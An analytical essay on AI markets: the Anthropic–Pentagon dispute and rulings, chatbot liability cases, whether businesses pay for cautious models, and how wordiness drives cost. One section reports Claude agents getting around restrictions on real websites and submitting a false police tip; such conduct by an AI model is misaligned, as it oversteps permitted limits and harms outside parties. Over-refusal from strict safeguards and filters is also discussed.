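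The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in either of these things, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was largely about who should decide. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception. He also warned that Anthropic might disable the model or alter its behavior during a military operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement for the America First Policy Institute, argued that a company may decline the government's business, but that a vendor creates uncertainty for the military when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

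On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of government technology. He also said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

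The two limits were contract terms, not dispositions of the model. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them on the military's version of Claude and couldn't see how the department was using it. If the Pentagon had bought the same model from a company without those terms, this dispute would not have arisen. But if OpenAI's deal included the same core limits, as Altman said, even the terms may not fully explain the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo.

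### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth's department had used two different laws to designate Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only reason for singling out Anthropic was distrust of the company. Lin doubted that the government sincerely feared sabotage. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a possible contract and written "I think we are very close here."

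The ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its vendors but could not use this power to punish a critic.

On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the government in a case concerning the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to keep it from performing national security work.

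Anthropic had argued that it could not alter a model once the military had installed it. But the Pentagon would soon need newer models, and Anthropic would train those too. Katsas had made this point at a hearing in May, saying "AI three months from now will be totally different", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). At the same hearing, Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

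Under the majority's reasoning, a company's values matter more than they did in the contract dispute itself. The Pentagon could exclude a vendor because of what its future models might refuse to do, even if its current model had never refused a military request. The department could guard against such refusals by testing, and Lin noted that it already evaluated each new Claude model before approving it. The government's record did not explain why those tests would miss a change in what a model refuses to do.

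On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Seventeen former officials from both parties backed Anthropic's request, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*).

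### How the military replaced Claude

In early March, the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a deadline it slightly missed. On September 10, Michael said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

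Michael told reporters that the change had improved the service. He said that people using Maven, a Palantir system for analyzing intelligence, liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. Michael had written the memo that justified removing Claude, so he had reason to praise its replacements. One official, speaking anonymously, told Vincent that they paid for Claude at home and could use it to do four hours of office work in 20 minutes. But the official attributed the difference to the limits of the Pentagon's own AI platform, such as its lack of AI agents, rather than to the models on it.

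Claude would probably have lost some military work even without the dispute. Michael thought the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, because the leading developer can change from month to month. Adding competitors would have reduced Claude's share, but the designation eliminated it.

In terms of the Price equation, this was selection without developer editing, because Anthropic lost the customer but kept its two limits. The protests over GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5 led to editing but no measurable selection.

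Treasury, the State Department and several other civilian agencies began cutting off Claude within days of Trump's order. On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked the order and the designation in her case, but the Washington court refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. As MeriTalk explained, the split rulings left Anthropic excluded from Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies.

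The government remained interested in Claude's capabilities after the dispute. In February, Hegseth had told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to use emergency powers to make the company supply it without restrictions. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. According to news reports that Lin cited, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying it around the same time.

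### How much revenue is at stake

The Pentagon's direct spending on any one developer is small by industry standards. Anthropic's main agreement with the department, from July 2025, was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. That yearly amount would be about 0.3% of OpenAI's revenue target for 2026. Losing a contract of that size would do much more harm to a small company that specializes in government work.

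Purchasing rules have a much larger effect when they extend to contractors. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would eliminate 50–100% of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the loss would be at least 20 times the maximum annual revenue from the Pentagon agreement. Anthropic had an interest in giving a high figure, but the government offered Lin no evidence against it. In April, however, the appeals court described the financial risk as "relatively contained".

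The losses Anthropic could document were much smaller. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company with worries about the designation. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The share of US businesses paying Anthropic was still rising in July, according to Ramp's data. But the court had blocked Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic since March, so these figures can't show what an enforced ban would have done.

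The neutrality order puts much less pressure on contractors. A company that sells software containing a language model to an agency has to provide information about that model, but it can use a different one in its own offices. When Trump signed the order, he encouraged "all American companies" to reject "poisonous Marxism" in technology, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order doesn't require them to, and a bank or hospital without federal contracts can ignore it when choosing a model.

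## Do companies choose cautious models to avoid liability and embarrassment?

Companies have good reason to want cautious models for customer-facing chatbots, since courts in Canada and Germany have held companies responsible for their chatbots' false claims. But there is little evidence that this concern determines much of what companies buy. Most business spending on AI seems to go to engineering work that customers never see, and a company that wants more caution can often add filters instead of switching models.

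### Who pays for a chatbot's mistakes?

When an airline's chatbot gives a customer bad advice about refunds, the airline may have to compensate the customer, answer to regulators and deal with news coverage. A customer who gets the same advice from ChatGPT usually bears the loss.

The founding case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already traveled. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused to give him a partial refund.

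The airline argued that it was not liable for information from a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this a "remarkable submission". He ruled that a company is responsible for everything on its website, including a chatbot's answers, and that customers don't have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt won C$812.02, including interest and fees.

PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) calls this kind of error confabulation, in which a system doesn't know the answer and makes up a plausible one. A chatbot that admitted doubt or passed the question to an employee would have avoided it. A model can be strict about dangerous requests, such as writing computer viruses, and still invent a refund policy. So the caution an airline needs most is different from the caution that annoyed users of Claude Fable 5.

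Private users may enjoy a chatbot that gives them what they want, but a shop that deploys an overly agreeable one can lose money. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses an unverified Reddit post from February 2026 about a chatbot that made up an 80% discount for a customer, who then placed an order of more than £8,000.

### The rulings since Moffatt

In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled against Aesthetify, a company that offers beauty treatments. Its chatbot had described the two managing directors, who are doctors, as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a qualification they don't hold. According to the judgment, which the consumer organization Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that its developer had trained it only on the company's own texts, which contained no such claim. The court still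 treated the answers as the company's own conduct.

Aesthetify had to pay €260 for the warning letter it had received, plus interest and the costs of the case. But if it culpably repeats the claims, it could be fined up to €250,000 each time. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

Later that month, a Munich court granted a publisher an interim injunction against Google over an AI-written search summary containing the false claim that the publisher ran subscription scams. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that the court saw the summary as Google's own statement because it included claims that were not in the pages it cited. The court also rejected the argument that users should have checked the answer themselves. Courts in Frankfurt and Hamburg had moved in the same direction in September 2025, under different laws.

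The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result. A user asked a chatbot about university admissions, and it gave a wrong campus address and promised ¥100,000 if the answer proved wrong. The user sued, and the court dismissed the claim. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that the chatbot's promise did not bind its developer, and that under Chinese law a developer is liable for errors only if at fault. According to Song and Wang, the developer had taken reasonable care by using common industry methods to improve accuracy and by warning users about mistakes.

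The Canadian and Chinese decisions conflict less than they seem to. Moffatt asked an airline about its own fares, while the user in Hangzhou asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university. People have much more reason to rely on a company's answers about its own business.

By June 2026 no US court seemed to have decided a similar case, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). Under a 2025 California law, a company can't avoid liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though it can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable. DLA Piper says the Canadian and German decisions may be a sign that courts will in effect hold even careful companies liable. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) think South African courts may well follow *Moffatt*, although none has ruled yet.

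### When caution pays for itself

Suppose a company's chatbot handles a million conversations a year. An ordinary model has a failure that costs $20,000 once in 100,000 conversations, and a cautious model has one once in 200,000. But the cautious model also sends an extra 1% of conversations to staff, at a cost of $5 each, and all of these are legitimate requests that the ordinary model would have handled.

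| | Ordinary model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 10 | 5 |
| Cost of failures | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Extra transfers to staff | 0 | 10,000 |
| Cost of extra transfers | $0 | $50,000 |
| Total | $200,000 | $150,000 |

The cautious model saves $100,000 in failures and costs $50,000 in staff time, so the company comes out $50,000 ahead. More generally, caution pays when

(p − q) × L > h × s

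where p and q are the two models' failure rates, L is the cost of a failure, h is the extra share of conversations that go to staff, and s is the cost of each transfer. Here the left side is 10 cents per conversation and the right side is 5 cents.

With the other figures unchanged, the less cautious model becomes the better financial choice if a failure costs less than $10,000, a transfer costs more than $10, or the cautious model either transfers more than an extra 2% of conversations or costs over 5 cents more per conversation. The cautious model's entire $50,000 advantage would also disappear if one in a hundred of the transferred customers gave up waiting and each lost sale cut profit by $500.

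Compensation as small as Moffatt's would not justify the cautious model. Avoiding five awards of C$812 would save about C$4,000, far less than the cost of the extra transfers. The argument for caution therefore depends on larger losses, such as legal fees, fines and bad publicity. Bad publicity is the hardest of these to price, but it can last a long time. Lawyers were still using the Air Canada case to warn clients in October 2026, more than two and a half years after the decision.

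Regulation can also make caution more expensive. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) describes a rule that takes effect on January 1, 2027. When a customer is stuck with a chatbot, the business must try to reach a person within 15 minutes or call the customer back. A company that has to hire more staff to meet that deadline will pay more for each unnecessary transfer.

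Few companies could do this calculation with real numbers, because the failures are so rare. A company with only 100,000 conversations a year would have a 37% chance of seeing no failures that year with the ordinary model and a 61% chance with the cautious one. A year without failures is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, so most buyers have to rely on tests, the developer's reputation or other companies' experience.

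A chatbot that misstates a refund policy to one customer will probably misstate it to others, so failures may come in batches. This makes a very expensive year more likely, even if the average cost stays the same. A small company that could not survive such a year might reasonably pay more for a cautious model than it would save on average.

### Adding caution without changing models

After receiving the warning letter, Aesthetify kept its chatbot but took it offline to have it reprogrammed. The model is now instructed to answer neutrally when a question contains the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter removes that word from its answers. The court took the ease of these changes as evidence that the company had controlled the chatbot all along.

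A company can therefore buy the most capable or cheapest model and add the caution itself. It can limit the chatbot to approved texts, have a second model check each answer, or send all questions about refunds to staff. These safeguards give much of the same protection with any model, so in the logit model the buyer puts less weight on a model's own caution.

Filters also have drawbacks. Aesthetify had advertised that some of its current or former doctors really were specialists, so a filter that removes the word would presumably stop the chatbot from mentioning a true qualification. This is also over-refusal, but here the customer's software causes it. Companies also tend to write filters for mistakes they already know about. The law firm Härting notes that nobody can foresee every answer when setting up a chatbot, so a company will often discover an unlawful claim only after the chatbot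 has made it.

Warnings and terms of use can also reduce liability, though not reliably. Warnings helped the developer in Hangzhou. Air Canada claimed that its contract terms protected it but failed to give the tribunal a copy, so *Moffatt* left open whether such terms could have protected the airline. In Hamm, Aesthetify argued that people know AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' correct profiles on its website, but it lost.

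Companies can also manage the risk through an indemnity, in which a vendor promises to cover certain legal claims against its customer. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all promised to defend business customers against claims that their models' output infringed copyright. Those promises don't cover a chatbot that invents a discount. An outside firm had built Aesthetify's chatbot, but the court still held Aesthetify responsible. A company in that position could try to recover its losses from the supplier, if their contract allowed it.

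Insurance can leave gaps too. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, drafted by the data company Verisk, to general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, so many would not have paid for an incorrect fare even without an exclusion. But a company whose policy excludes AI would have to pay a defamation claim over its chatbot from its own funds. Exclusions therefore give companies a stronger reason to choose a cautious model, though a broad indemnity would weaken that reason.

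### What buyers say

In 2024 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures asked organizations why they had switched to a new language model. The most common reason was security and safety (46%), followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%), according to its report, as quoted by the software developer Willison (2024).

This is weak evidence that companies want cautious models. The first category combines two concerns, so a bank worried about leaking customer data would give the same answer as one worried about its chatbot insulting customers. Performance and expanded capabilities are separate categories, even though both concern what a model can do. Between 42% and 83% of organizations cited at least one of them, depending on how much the two groups overlapped, so capability may well have been the most common reason for switching.

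Menlo Ventures has since put more emphasis on performance. In mid-2025 its partner Tim Tully said that teams were "prioritizing real performance in production", as BigDATAwire reported. In its latest survey of business AI, *2026* (2026), Menlo summarizes the market with the phrase "money follows capability".

Menlo is a common source for figures on business spending, but it has invested in Anthropic. It estimates that Anthropic's share of company spending on model APIs rose from 40% to 55% in a year, while OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31% and Google's fell from 21% to 9%. In an earlier survey, a16z, which has invested in OpenAI, put OpenAI's share of enterprise spending at about 56%. The two firms surveyed companies at different times and may have counted different kinds of spending, but each found that the company it had invested in was ahead.

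Ramp's payment records show what businesses pay for, so they don't depend on survey answers. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8% of US businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic in October 2026 and 40.6% paid OpenAI. A business counts as a customer if it made any payment during the month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*), so a firm with one subscription counts as much as one that spends millions. The sample leans toward technology companies and leaves out large firms that manage their spending through other providers (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*).

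### Is it Claude's caution or its coding?

Anthropic promotes itself as a company that takes safety seriously, and its share of business customers has grown quickly. Companies may be buying Claude because it is good at writing software, so this growth is not clear evidence that they choose it for its caution.

Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October AI spending that Ramp could classify by department, while customer support teams accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. Menlo similarly finds that coding is the largest market for AI applications, at $34.0 billion out of $77.3 billion. If companies were buying Claude for its caution, one would expect much of the spending to come instead from departments that deal with customers, where a mistake can lead to a lawsuit or a headline.

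The rapid growth of AI use in customer support could make caution more important. But Kharazian expects support teams to choose cheaper and faster models over the most advanced ones. If so, the buyers most exposed to a chatbot's mistakes will also be especially sensitive to price.

Coding also fits the timing of Anthropic's growth better than caution does. Menlo's 2024 report linked Anthropic's early gains to companies that moved from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when Sonnet became the leading model. In the week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, traffic from AI agents tripled on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. Menlo credits Opus 4.5 with letting AI carry out long tasks with little supervision.

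Anthropic's growth then slowed in the third quarter of 2026, when revenue rose 45% from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls this disappointing by the company's standards and attributes it largely to how its models compared with competitors' in practical use. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 with unusually strict safeguards. If customers chose Anthropic mainly for its caution, growth should have slowed less in a period when its safeguards were stricter and its models less competitive.

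Business customers did object to one precaution in that period, the requirement that Anthropic keep Fable users' data for 30 days. Сизов reported that Kharazian blamed this requirement, along with the price, for Fable's weak sales. The objection was to data handling, not to Claude's behavior, so companies can care a great deal about security and still give little weight to how cautious the model is.

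The growth of SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, is also hard to explain by caution. Despite the scandals over Grok's antisemitic posts and sexualized images, the share of businesses paying the company rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, to 6.3%, the largest increase Kharazian reported. He attributes the rise partly to the company's coding product. A business can use Grok to write software without letting it talk to customers, which largely avoids the risk of embarrassment.

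Claude's caution may therefore be spreading among businesses mostly because it comes with a strong coding model. But spending totals can't rule out that caution sometimes matters. A hospital or bank may consider only models that its lawyers have approved, and then choose among them by capability. Caution can also be part of coding well, since a programmer doesn't want an agent that deletes files without asking. A better test would compare each AI developer's share of spending in customer support with its share in engineering. If Anthropic's models did better in support than others of similar price and quality, caution would be a more plausible explanation for their adoption.

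### Did misbehaving agents cost Anthropic sales?

A model that can act for itself poses different risks, because it can cause damage without anyone relying on what it says. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders.

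The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points in October, after rising by only about 0.2 points in the previous two months combined. OpenAI's share stayed flat. If businesses punish this kind of behavior quickly, Anthropic should have lost customers that month.

Spending is a better measure than the number of customers, because 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from companies in Ramp's data. Either developer could lose a lot of revenue while losing few customers. Spending was less favorable to Anthropic, as businesses' spending on its tokens grew by 0.5% in October, compared with 2.1% for OpenAI's.

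Even if the incident report caused the entire gap, it would have cost Anthropic only about 1.6% of its monthly token sales to these businesses. It probably caused much less than that, since OpenAI's models had also become more competitive. But Anthropic might have grown faster than OpenAI without the report, in which case the loss could have been larger.

October was also too early to see the full reaction. Buyers had only had about three weeks to respond, and companies with long contracts or slow security reviews might not change suppliers for months. The incidents occurred in Anthropic's own evaluations and internal work, so its customers had not suffered the damage, and some may have been reassured that the company disclosed the problem. Customers would have a much stronger reason to leave if an agent deleted their records.

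Customers can also restrict what an agent can do. Anthropic responded to the incidents by suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations, which protects outside websites even if the model's behavior stays the same. A business can let an agent read its records but not change them, or require an employee to approve every payment. These limits make an agent less useful, so a model that needs fewer of them should be worth more to a business. Ramp's October figures are too broad to show whether businesses pay extra for such a model.

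## How do wordiness and long deliberation change what a model costs?

A model with a lower price per token can cost more to use than a competitor if it writes more or deliberates longer. In September 2026, two leading models had the same list prices and the same overall test score, but one cost more than twice as much per task, largely because it produced nearly three times as much text. Buyers seem to respond only moderately to such differences. One reasonable estimate is that if a model's cost per task rose by 20%, it would lose about 13% of its tasks, though the evidence comes mostly from a single marketplace.

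### Tokens the user never reads

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four kinds of token that API customers pay for. Prompt tokens are the text a customer sends, and completion tokens are the visible answer. Reasoning tokens are the working a model writes before it answers, which users often can't see in full. Cache tokens are repeated text, such as standing instructions, that the provider has already processed and charges much less for. Models generate text one token at a time, which makes output expensive. For the median model in the study, completion tokens cost three times as much as prompt tokens.

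What a customer pays depends on the model's dispositions as well as its list price. If a model restates the question, adds three warnings and checks a correct answer twice, the customer pays for all of it.

Cost per task is the price per token times the number of tokens used. Suppose model A costs $10 per million tokens and uses 2,000 for a typical task, which comes to 2 cents. If model B costs $8 per million tokens but uses 4,000 for the same task, the task costs 3.2 cents, which is 60% more even though each token is 20% cheaper.

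An employee's waiting time can cost more than the tokens. If both models write 100 tokens a second, A takes 20 seconds and B takes 40. An employee who earns $36 an hour costs a cent a second, so if they sit idle, the wait and the tokens together cost 22 cents with A and 43.2 cents with B. If they do something else in the meantime, or the job runs overnight, the delay costs almost nothing.

A real comparison gives similar proportions. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol (Max) vs. Grok 4.5 (High)*, Sol writes 102 tokens a second and Grok writes 60, but users wait 92 seconds for Sol's answer to begin and 11 for Grok's. Sol takes 77 seconds longer to finish a response, which would cost 77 cents of the same employee's time. If Sol reasons as fast as it writes, it produces about 9,300 tokens during the 92-second wait, for which OpenAI charges about 19 cents. The wait may still be worthwhile, since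 Sol solved 40% of the tasks in one test of computer work and Grok solved 11%.

People on a flat monthly subscription don't pay for each token, but a wordy model uses up their allowance sooner. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises the new models' shorter output partly as a way to get more done within that allowance.

### What leading models spend on the same tests

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, gives them the same tests and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. It also calculates the average cost of a task, using token counts from the providers. These figures are from September 2026, with each model at its highest effort setting.

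| Model | Price per million tokens (input/output) | Score relative to GPT-6 Astra | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10/$50 | 0 | $7.63 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10/$50 | 0 | $3.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4/$20 | −6 | $1.99 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2/$10 | −5 | $1.05 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2/$10 | −1 | $0.72 |

Fable 5.1 and Astra are unusually easy to compare because the basic prices listed for Fable in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* match what OpenAI charged for Astra. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable used 78,000. At $50 per million output tokens, those cost $1.35 for Astra and $3.90 for Fable, a difference that explains about 58% of the gap in total cost.

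Most of the rest presumably comes from input. An agent works in turns, and at each turn the model receives the earlier turns again, so the customer pays again for what the model already wrote, usually at the lower price for cached input. In a separate test of office work, Fable took 60 turns per task and Astra took 24.

A buyer who looks only at output length can therefore misjudge what a model costs. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol wrote roughly 10–30% more than GPT-6 Sol but cost 31% less per task. OpenAI had kept the basic prices the same but raised the discount on cached input from 90% to 95%, which halved the price of having the model reread the same text.

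Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 is a real example of model B. It normally costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8. Yet Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) put the model's cost at $2.29 per task, about 15% more than Opus, for a slightly lower score. If both models used a similar mix of token types, Sonnet used nearly twice as many tokens as Opus. Anthropic initially sold Sonnet at a one-third discount. If the discount applied to every type of token, a task cost about $1.53, less than with Opus, so early customers would not have noticed the higher cost until the discount ended.

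Short output can also be a sign of worse work, and a customer who has to ask again pays for two answers. In the office test, Astra took about half as many turns as GPT-5.6 Sol but scored about 45 Elo points lower, which means losing roughly 56% of comparisons between the two. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points below its predecessor on a test of software questions. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) attributes the drop to answers that left out key facts.

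### When is deliberation wasted?

Researchers call unnecessary deliberation overthinking. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that early reasoning models often solved a problem and then solved it again by other methods. When a model ended with the right answer, its first attempt was already right more than 92% of the time. Rechecking easy problems was mostly wasted effort, although a customer can't know in advance which answers need rechecking.

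Overthinking can also make the work worse. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron and colleagues (2025) examined about 4,000 attempts by AI agents to fix software. Agents that reasoned at length about what a program might do, instead of running it to find out, tended to solve fewer problems. This is only a correlation, and hard problems probably cause both long reasoning and failure. But when the researchers generated several attempts and kept the one with the least overthinking, performance improved by almost 30% and computing costs fell by 43%.

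Some of the deliberation serves a value. *Deliberative Alignment*, by Guan and colleagues (2024), describes how OpenAI trained models to recall its safety rules and reason about them before answering. If this took 200 tokens, it would add 10% to the output of a 2,000-token task but less than 1% to that of a 27,000-token one, so short requests would have the largest percentage increase in cost. A company running a simple chatbot with millions of users might notice the increase, but a programmer using an agent probably would not.

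The same 200 tokens could also prevent an expensive mistake. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test of business software in which a model gets no credit for a task if it breaks a restriction. A business that had to undo such an action could easily lose more than the fraction of a cent it saved on reasoning.

Clarifying questions involve a similar tradeoff, but the user's time matters most. If a user takes 30 seconds to answer a question but five minutes to discover that the model misunderstood them, asking saves time on average when the chance of a misunderstanding is above 10% and wastes time when it is lower.

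*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to consider how its reply would affect the rest of the conversation, which made it ask more useful questions. In a study with 201 participants, this raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. Cost comparisons can miss this benefit. In the largest office-work test in the Intelligence Index, the instructions tell models they can't interact with the user, so a model that would have asked a good question has to guess.

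### Why raters reward long answers

People who rate answers don't usually pay for them by the token. A longer answer is more likely to contain what they wanted, and it can look more careful. AI judges can learn the same preference for length from human ratings. If a judge uses a checklist, a longer answer is also more likely to cover each item. Training a model on such ratings makes long answers more common, much as OpenAI's thumbs-up signal encouraged flattery. Buyers who pay by the token may not share the raters' preference.

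In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured how verbosity affects results on AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The reference model was a version of GPT-4. That same version won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be verbose.

They then fitted a statistical model that predicted the judge's choices partly from the difference in length, and used it to estimate the results for answers of equal length. The concise version's win rate rose to 41.9% and the verbose version's fell to 51.6%. The correction also raised the correlation between the model ranking and human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

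Those votes also favor longer answers. In *Does Style Matter?*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024) adjusted the Arena's rankings for length and formatting, and found that length had by far the larger influence. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. A buyer who relied on the original ranking could have chosen a model that was worse and more expensive to run.

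Adjusting scores for length can go too far, because some questions need a long answer. Tests with a definite result don't need the adjustment, because padding doesn't raise the score. Much of the Intelligence Index now depends on such results, such as whether a program passes its tests or an answer is correct. But in the index's main office-work test, AI judges still compare the quality and presentation of documents, which could favor longer ones. Artificial Analysis does report length-adjusted scores for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations outside the index.

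### How much usage would a wordier model lose?

Price elasticity is the percentage change in usage that follows a 1% change in price. Nobody seems to have measured the equivalent for wordiness, but if buyers care about what a task costs, they should respond to longer answers much as they do to higher prices.

Most estimates of how sensitive buyers are to price use data from the developer platform OpenRouter. *State of AI* (2026), a study by OpenRouter and a16z, compares models and finds almost no relationship between price and usage, with a 10% lower price associated with only 0.5–0.7% more usage. But better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular, so this comparison makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are.

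Demirer and colleagues tried to remove this bias by comparing the many companies that host the same open-source models at different prices. Their estimate was −0.55 without any adjustment for quality, −1.08 when they compared hosts of the same model, and −1.11 when they also controlled for lasting differences between the hosts. In a later paper, Lisk (2026) estimated an average of −0.78 across models on OpenRouter.

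If a model starts using 20% more tokens per task at the same price per token, the number of tasks is multiplied by 1.2 to the power of the elasticity.

| Source of estimate | Elasticity | Change in tasks | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI* | about −0.06 | −1% | +19% |
| Demirer and colleagues, no adjustment for quality | −0.55 | −10% | +9% |
| Lisk | −0.78 | −13% | +4% |
| Demirer and colleagues, same model | −1.11 | −18% | −2% |

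Lisk's estimate probably fits this question best. The comparison between hosts may overstate the loss, because customers can avoid a host's price by getting the same model elsewhere, but switching hosts doesn't make a model less wordy. Part of the price sensitivity in that comparison also comes from OpenRouter's software, which picks a host automatically unless the customer specifies one.

The calculation assumes that the extra words are worth nothing to the buyer, that competitors don't react, and that the whole bill rises by 20%. The last assumption is too strong for agents. Output made up about 41% of Astra's cost per task, so 20% more output would have raised the bill by only about 8%, before counting the cost of rereading the extra output. With Lisk's elasticity, that increase would lose Astra about 6% of its tasks. Buyers may also be slower to notice wordiness than a price increase,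 because developers announce their prices but buyers have to work out token use from their bills.

Other evidence suggests a larger response. *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that when OpenAI discounted its two smaller GPT-5.6 models, daily use on OpenRouter rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. Use of Sol, which had no discount, rose 11%. Even an 80% discount would imply elasticities of about −1.1 for Terra and −1.6 for Luna, and a smaller discount would imply stronger ones. However, the two models started with only 0.7% of OpenRouter's tokens, and a well-publicized discount attracts people who would not notice if a model became 20% more concise.

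OpenRouter's customers are also unusually free to switch. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reconstructs almost three years of the platform's usage from archived web pages and notes that a buyer can change models by editing one string of text. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI tokens and find that seven in ten of its accounts use at least two providers. A company with a single supplier and a long contract would probably respond less, at least at first.

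With Lisk's elasticity, customers use the wordier model for 13% fewer tasks, but its developer sells 4% more tokens and so earns slightly more from the API, though it also has to pay for computing the extra tokens. This weakens the market pressure on developers to make their models concise. OpenAI still promotes its models' low token use, apparently because it expects brevity to win customers from its competitors.

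### Can buyers choose how long a model deliberates?

Customers can increasingly choose how much a model deliberates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists six effort settings, from "none" to "max", with medium as the default. For GPT-6 Astra, the cost per task in Artificial Analysis's tests ranged from $0.82 at low effort to $3.26 at max. A customer who finds Astra too slow can turn the effort down instead of switching to another model. Google offers a similar choice between models. According to Willison, it launched Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon at the same price per token, but Argon uses fewer tokens per turn.

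Models at the same effort setting can still cost different amounts to run. When Fable 5.1 and Astra were both run at max effort, one used nearly three times as many tokens as the other. Customers also have to test which setting is good enough for each kind of work, and a small business may never do so.

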